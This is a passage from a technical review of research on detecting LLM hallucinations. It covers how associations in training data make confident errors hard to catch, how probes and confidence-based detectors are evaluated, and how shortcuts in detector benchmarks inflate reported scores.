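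An infinitely wide network doesn't automatically meet the theorem's conditions either. The narrow-spike condition comes from *Mind the spikes* (2023), by Haas and colleagues, who show that in a fixed number of dimensions, benign overfitting requires a function with large derivatives, meaning one that changes very sharply. They extend the result to wide networks, and in their experiments such networks fit noisy training data and still generalized well. But Wang and colleagues don't show that trained language models meet this condition or the one about dimensions.

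If memorizing one fact also changes a model's answers to similar questions, the model may confuse Ada Ruth with Ada Mary. This interference, which is separate from correlation, could make detection worse in the coin-toss region too.

The theorem does not apply to linear probes, because it concerns only the size of the model's output, and a probe uses the activations that come before that output. The evidence against probes is the decline that Wang and colleagues measured in experiments.

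### Judging answers and generating them

Kalai and colleagues also use the model's own probabilities to sort answers, but they do it to explain why models hallucinate in the first place. They set up a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from a set E of plausible errors. Any language model can act as a classifier here, by accepting a text if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If V is the set of valid texts, then

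generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, unlike the δ in the previous theorem. It compares how often the model's own output has a probability above the threshold with how often real text does. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, because otherwise multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor, and rescaling the whole distribution to add up to 1, would reduce the training loss. Later training can change this. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models shouldn't hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated.

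In the example with 100 possible birth cities, if new Lowells do exist and their birthplaces are chosen by the same procedure as before, each person has one valid answer and 99 errors. The threshold is therefore 1/99. When ρ is zero, an ideal model gives each city a probability of 1/100. This is below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every city, including the true one, and is wrong on half of the examples. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/99, or about 99 percent, which matches the error rate of a model that picks a city at random.

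When ρ is 0.9, the model gives Leeds a probability of 0.901 and every other city 0.001. The classifier accepts only Leeds and is wrong on 5 percent of the examples, so the bound drops to 9 percent. In this account, correlation helps because it turns an arbitrary fact into a partly learnable pattern. The theorem that links hallucinations to facts that appear only once covers only the case without correlation, since it assumes that the answers to different questions are independent and random.

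A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time on Is-It-Valid can be useless as a hallucination detector. If the model always outputs its most likely city, it answers "Leeds" for every new Lowell, and the classifier accepts all of these answers, including the roughly 10 percent that are false. The classifier does well on Is-It-Valid because the errors there are random cities, which are rarely Leeds. A hallucination detector has to catch the errors the model actually makes, and here the model's false answers are all "Leeds".

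### Competing associations

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, describe how a correlation could produce such an answer. They look at subsequences, which are tokens that appear in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. The association between a subsequence a of the prompt and a subsequence b of the output is

Ψ(b, a) = log [P(b appears, given a) / P(b appears)]

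If Leeds is the answer for 1 percent of all people but 90.1 percent of people named Lowell, the association between "Lowell" and "Leeds" is log 90.1, or 4.5. Without a correlation, it would be zero. If the subsequences of a prompt act independently, the log probability of an output is its usual log probability plus its association with each subsequence. The model hallucinates when this total is higher for a false output than for the true one.

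Sun and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, one association with a false answer is much stronger than anything that favours the true answer, and the model is overconfident, as with Ada Ruth at a ρ of 0.9. In the second, the associations are about equal, or all close to zero, and the answer depends on random sampling, as with Ada Ruth at a ρ of zero. A confidence score should work much better in the second situation.

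The independence assumption is unrealistic for names. "Lowell" and "Ruth Lowell" overlap, and both could have an association of 4.5 with Leeds. Adding these associations as if they were independent would give Leeds a probability of about 81, but a probability can't exceed 1. Sun and colleagues present this part of their work as an intuitive perspective rather than a rigorous proof.

They also give a reason why a model might rely on a surname rather than a full name. In a simplified transformer, they bound how strongly training corrects a subsequence's association, and this bound grows with the subsequence's frequency and the size of the model's error. A surname that many people share appears far more often than any one person's full name, so training can correct the surname's association faster.

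In one example, a text about a successful singer born in New York ends with "He is El". Olmo-7B, an open model, completed the name as Elton John, who wasn't born there. Elvis Crespo would have fitted. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John, who wrote songs for that film, a more likely completion, even though the sentence doesn't help identify the singer.

Sun and colleagues searched each prompt systematically for such triggers, looking for the tokens that best reproduced a hallucination when everything else changed. When they kept half of the tokens, the same hallucination came back in an average of 46.5 percent of altered prompts for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5 percent for Olmo. When they chose the tokens with the best existing method, the averages were 19.8 and 27.5 percent.

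Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could also measure what share of the documents containing a trigger also contained the hallucinated words. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the hallucination. That is good evidence that associations in natural training text cause some hallucinations, at least in this model. But they didn't test hallucination detectors, so their results don't show whether these hallucinations are harder to detect than others.

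## Evidence from models trained on natural text

In models trained on ordinary text, detectors also do worse on hallucinations that follow strong associations. This evidence is less clean than that from the experiment with invented people, and some detectors still catch many of these errors. A detector can also learn a misleading correlation from its own training data and then fail on new questions.

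### Co-occurrence in Wikipedia

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on SimpleQA, counting an answer as hallucinated if it disagreed with the reference. Nobody knows ρ for a real question, so they estimated the strength of the association from Wikipedia:

1. They asked each question ten times and took the model's most common answer.
2. A language model listed the entities (people, organizations and so on) in the question and in that answer.
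3. They found the set A of articles that mention the question's entities and the set B of articles that mention the answer's.
4. They computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If 300 articles mention the question's entities, 200 mention the answer's entities, and 100 mention both, the union has 400 articles and J is 100/400, or 0.25.

They sorted the questions into five buckets by J. As J rose, the models rated their own confidence higher and gave the same answer more often. They also tested the five detectors from the invented-people experiment on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3. All five got steadily worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance in the top bucket. The paper reports TPR at 5 percent FPR only for the invented-people experiment. If "barely better than chance" means an AUROC of 0.55, the formula for normally distributed scores predicts a TPR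 of about 7 percent at that FPR.

In one example, the model was asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve was elected to in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy, so its association with the wrong answer is about eight times as strong. Wang and colleagues think the model was very likely trained on the correct fact.

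Adve's own name is also more closely associated with the ACM, by 0.0006 to 0.0002. Even a strong link can have a value this small. If 10 articles mention a person and 10,000 mention an organization, J can't exceed 0.001, even if all 10 also mention the organization.

### What the buckets may be measuring

Because of this ceiling, questions that pair an obscure person with a well-known answer will tend to have a low J. A model is often unsure about obscure people, so its wrong answers about them should be easy to detect. Part of the trend across buckets could therefore come from how well known the entities are.

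J also depends on the model's own answer. A correct answer often shares articles with the question because those articles state the fact, so the top bucket may contain more correct answers. Average confidence would then be higher in that bucket even if wrong answers were no more confident there. Wang and colleagues write that the models are more confident even when wrong, but they describe the plotted averages only as averages over "model responses". This problem doesn't explain the drop in detection, because detection is measured by comparing wrong answers with correct ones in the same bucket.

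A better test would compare questions about equally well-known people whose associations differ in strength. The invented people provided this control, because only ρ changed.

### Hallucinations about familiar subjects

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* measures how much an answer depends on the subject's name instead of counting articles. The researchers had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 statements based on Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's output distribution changed.

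A false answer counted as "associated" if the distribution moved further than it did on average for correct answers. An example is "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, because his name often appears near the city's name. Other false answers, such as a guess about a stranger, counted as "unassociated". Llama produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

The table gives the published AUROCs for each kind against correct answers. The TPRs at 5 percent FPR are predictions from the formula.

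| Detector | AUROC, associated | AUROC, unassociated | Predicted TPR, associated | Predicted TPR, unassociated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 17 | 67 |
| Probe on the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 14 | 60 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 9 | 63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 5 | 45 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 4 | 48 |

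The last detector uses only the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. It does as well on unassociated hallucinations as the model's own probabilities, so other detectors may also work partly by recognizing obscure subjects. Popularity doesn't help with associated hallucinations, because these, like correct answers, are about popular subjects. Among the least popular subjects, 1 percent of answers were associated hallucinations and 94 percent were unassociated ones. Among the most popular, 14 percent were associated and 34 percent were unassociated.

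These results support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that associations make hallucinations harder to detect, but fame and association rise together, which makes the SimpleQA buckets hard to interpret. The overlap between associated hallucinations and correct answers is also partly due to the definition, which selects hallucinations that use the subject's name as heavily as correct answers do. But the two also resemble each other in ways that weren't used for labelling, such as the size of the subject's activation vectors.

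### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at wrong answers that a model gives every time. They sampled 15 more answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Their tests used trivia and school science questions (TriviaQA and SciQ) and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the ranges of AUROC over the eight combinations:

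| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Same-set probe plus a second model's activations | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy has to fail on self-consistent errors, because the definition requires all the answers to agree, so the probes' results are more informative. Probes also do worse on these errors but remain far above chance. The formula predicts that a probe trained on the same questions would catch 24 to 45 percent of them at 5 percent FPR, which is a milder failure than in the SimpleQA study or for associated hallucinations. The three studies don't select the same errors, since a model can repeat a wrong answer without relying heavily on the subject's name.

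The second model receives the question and the answer, and a probe on its activations contributes to the score. Adding this model helps because different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If correlations in widely used web text caused most of these errors, we might expect more overlap. But the larger model may have learned the facts well enough to avoid the errors despite the same correlations. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause.

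They also counted errors in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors, which are harder to detect, therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also reports confident hallucinations, including cases where the model has the knowledge to answer correctly, and finds that existing mitigation methods do little to reduce them. *HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and by how certain it is. The first distinction matters because a model trained on text containing the right answer, unlike one asked about an invented person, may still be able to produce that answer if something in the question changes.

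### Removing the phrase that misleads the model

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to detect hallucinations. In one example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton played with the All-Stars. The model picks Clapton, possibly because the record label is much more strongly associated with him.

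They describe this as a competition between two "keys", one that retrieves the right answer and one that retrieves the wrong one:

P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [π(r) / π(w)] × [P(x | r) / P(x | w)]

Here π is how common each key was in pretraining, and P(x | key) is how strongly the wording of the question x is associated with that key. If the wrong key was three times as common as the right one and the wording fits it twice as well, the two factors together favour the wrong answer by 6 to 1.

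To test the first factor, Tong and colleagues trained three existing models further on facts about 50 pairs of invented people. They varied how much more often a shared fact appeared with one person than with the other. Raising this imbalance from zero to its maximum increased their measure of the model's preference from 0.03 to 0.23 for Qwen2.5, from 0.01 to 0.56 for Ministral-3, and from almost zero to 0.06 for Llama-3.2. This is causal evidence that frequency shifts answers in models first trained on natural text, although the team trained only the last four blocks of each model.

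Strong associations were about equally common in correct and incorrect answers, so their strength alone can't identify hallucinations. The detector instead tests what happens without them:

1. It neutralizes each phrase in the question in turn and measures how the model's preference between its answer and an alternative changes.
2. It removes an influential phrase and repeats the measurements on the rest.
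3. A trained classifier turns both sets of measurements into a score.

Removing a misleading phrase should change a wrong answer to the right one, while removing a phrase that supported a right answer should mostly leave the model with no clear answer.

The table shows AUROCs with Llama-3.1-8B. The first column covers questions about scientists for which a separate check showed that the model knew the relevant facts. The last column covers detectors trained on questions about scientists and tested on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

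| Detector | Scientists | TriviaQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | New subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase removal | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.931 |
| Hidden-state probe (SAPLMA) | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.612 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.790 | |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.708 | 0.503 | |

Only AUROC is available for this comparison, and from it the formula predicts a TPR on the scientist questions of 60 percent for phrase removal and 6 percent for semantic entropy. So when an association prevents confidence scores from detecting a hallucination, another detector may still detect it. On the full set of scientist questions, including those where the model lacks the facts, the AUROC of phrase removal falls to 0.794.

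The detector has an advantage in this test because each scientist question offers two candidate answers, so when the model is wrong, the alternative is correct. For an open question, someone has to supply a plausible alternative. Tong and colleagues used a language model to do this for GSM8K.

The results also only partly fit the proposed mechanism. The researchers classify a distracting context as the cause of 11 percent of the errors on TriviaQA, where phrase removal works best, and 47 percent on GSM8K, where it works worst. They warn that this classification isn't strictly comparable between question sets, and they attribute the weak result on mathematics to errors that build up over several steps. Still, the detector must also be picking up something besides distracting contexts on TriviaQA.

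### Training after pretraining

All four models in the SimpleQA study were trained further after pretraining, so the study can't show which stage made their hallucinations hard to detect. Kalai and colleagues expect later training to worsen calibration, but we can't infer the change in detection from the change in calibration.

Suppose a model has 80 percent confidence in its correct answers and 50 percent in its wrong ones, and later training raises these to 99 and 95 percent. The model is now badly overconfident, but its confidence still ranks the answers in the same order, so neither AUROC nor TPR at 5 percent FPR has changed. However, an operator who kept flagging answers below 65 percent would now flag nothing. Conversely, a model that is right 70 percent of the time and always has 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for detection.

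A direct test would run the same detector on a model before and after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, suggests that instruction tuning may make true and false answers easier to separate with a probe, but leaves the comparison with base models to future work. Tan and colleagues, however, suggest that supervised training may cause some self-consistent errors. According to *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for testing model safety, recent work has found that reasoning models can be overconfident while hallucinating. This report is second-hand and gives no detection rates.

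*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* measures the effect of refusal training, which gave mixed results with synthetic people. The researchers trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 others that it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82 percent of those with unassociated hallucinations, 28 percent of those with associated ones, and 29.5 percent of those it had answered correctly before the training. If a refusal counts as a flag, the last figure is the FPR, and the TPR for associated hallucinations is no better than chance. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for them to only 33 percent.

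Fine-tuning for a special field can have a much larger effect on how often a model hallucinates. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, had versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct summarize 240 financial texts. The original model invented a sum of money in 5.4 percent of cases. After training on 1,000 examples of financial writing, the rate was 82.5 percent, and after 2,500 more examples of financial questions and arithmetic, it was 90.8 percent. (The abstract gives the last figure as 98 percent.)

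The amount of training doesn't explain the second increase. A model trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone had a rate of 64.6 percent, although this was partly because it got stuck repeating sentences.

Li and Liu sort hallucinations into three levels by how hard they are to detect. A pattern search can find an invented amount with a currency sign. Detecting an invented number without a currency sign requires checking it against the source, and detecting a vague claim such as "stable debt levels" requires understanding the text. They report how often each kind of hallucination occurs, but not the TPR or AUROC of any detector.

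Even so, their results matter to a detector's operator because the base rate is so much higher after fine-tuning. With a TPR of 15 percent and an FPR of 5 percent, precision would be about 15 percent on the original model's summaries and 93 percent after the first round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could also change the TPR and FPR. The fine-tuned models often inserted the same memorized figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", into summaries of unrelated texts. Repeated sampling would probably miss such an error because the samples would agree, but a comparison with the source would find it.

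### Shortcuts in the detector's training data

A detector can rely on a correlation in its data just as a language model can. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined ReDeEP, a detector that compares how much a model uses a source text with how much it uses its own memory. ReDeEP had some of the best published results on RAGTruth, which contains three tasks: summarizing news, answering questions from a text, and turning structured data into prose. With three Llama models, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.82 on the whole test set, but never above 0.67 on any single task.

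The difference arises because models hallucinate far more often when they write from structured data. The published percentages for Llama-2-7B are consistent with a test set of 150 responses per task, with 123 hallucinated responses for structured data, 52 for questions and 51 for summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried flagging all responses in the structured data task and no others. This rule has an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for two versions of ReDeEP.

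By these counts, the rule catches 123 of 226 hallucinations (54 percent) and flags 27 of 224 factual responses (12 percent). Its TPR at 5 percent FPR is therefore zero, so that measure would reveal the rule's weakness. But a detector that recognized the task and added a little random variation to each score could flag 11 factual responses and about 50 hallucinated ones, for a TPR of 22 percent. That would compare reasonably well with many published values, although the detector would never catch a hallucination in a summary or an answer to a question. Reporting results separately for each task would reveal the problem.

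The structured data prompts are in JSON, which is full of brackets and quotation marks, and a linear probe on Llama-2's activations recognized them perfectly. A linear probe for hallucinations also did better than ReDeEP with this model, with modest AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69 on the separate tasks. But detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth did not generalize to SQuAD, another set of questions about texts, where their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55.

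### Near-perfect scores on HaluEval

Aiersilan reports AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998 for linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The dataset was HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a text containing the relevant knowledge. These scores may have a similar cause, although nobody has shown that they do.

The benchmark in this test supplied the answers, so the tested models didn't write them. Each question had a correct answer and a false one generated by another language model. If the correct and false answers differ in length or style, a probe can separate them by those differences instead of by their truth. The entropy of attention in the network's first block, before the model has done much processing, reaches an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 on its own. Aiersilan explains this as attention concentrating on the parts of the text that support a correct answer. But a longer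 answer gives the last token more tokens to attend to, which can raise the entropy.

Some of the ability is probably real, since the same kind of probe reaches 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA, where the wrong choices imitate common human errors. But Tong and colleagues tested a detector modelled on Aiersilan's using answers that Llama had chosen or written itself. Its AUROC was 0.646 on the full set of scientist questions and 0.873 on TriviaQA.

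Training a classifier on only the words of the HaluEval answers would help settle the question, as it did when Volodichev and colleagues found such clues in HaluBench. Testing the probes on another dataset would help too, and Aiersilan names this as a next step. The test set is also small. It holds a fifth of the 400 items and only about 40 factual answers, so a 5 percent limit allows two false positives.

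### A 5 percent threshold on new answers

Detectors sometimes transfer to new data better than they did from RAGTruth to SQuAD. Tan and colleagues' probes kept most of their ability when moved between trivia and science questions, which are similar in form. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Probes generally performed well in a language they had been trained on, even where the model answered far fewer questions correctly. Probes trained only on English did poorly in the other languages, but adding training examples from those languages reduced the gap.

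Datta and colleagues measured AUROC, which can't show how a threshold set in advance will perform on new questions. Suppose that a detector's scores for hallucinated and other answers are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that hallucinated answers score 1.5 higher on average, and that the operator sets the threshold for an FPR of 5 percent. New questions shift every score by the same amount, perhaps because they need longer answers. The AUROC stays at 0.86, but the FPR and the true positive rate at that threshold change. The table gives the precision when 5 percent of answers are hallucinated.

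| Shift in all scores | FPR | TPR | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.4 | 13 | 62 |
| −0.5 | 1.6 | 26 | 46 |
| 0 | 5 | 44 | 32 |
| +0.5 | 13 | 64 | 21 |
| +1 | 26 | 80 | 14 |

An upward shift of half a standard deviation in the detector's scores more than doubles the false alarms. A downward shift is harder to notice because users see fewer flags and a larger share of them are correct, while the detector misses most hallucinations. A published TPR at 5 percent FPR on the new data would hide both problems, because researchers use the new labels to set the threshold for that figure.

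An operator can correct such a shift by recalibrating on factual answers to the new questions. Recalibrating doesn't help if the detector no longer ranks hallucinated answers above factual ones. When Dubanowska and colleagues ran ReDeEP on a dataset called Dolly with the settings tuned for RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.50. Its TPR was still 87 percent, but the published figures fit a detector that caught 33 of 38 hallucinations and raised 51 false alarms.
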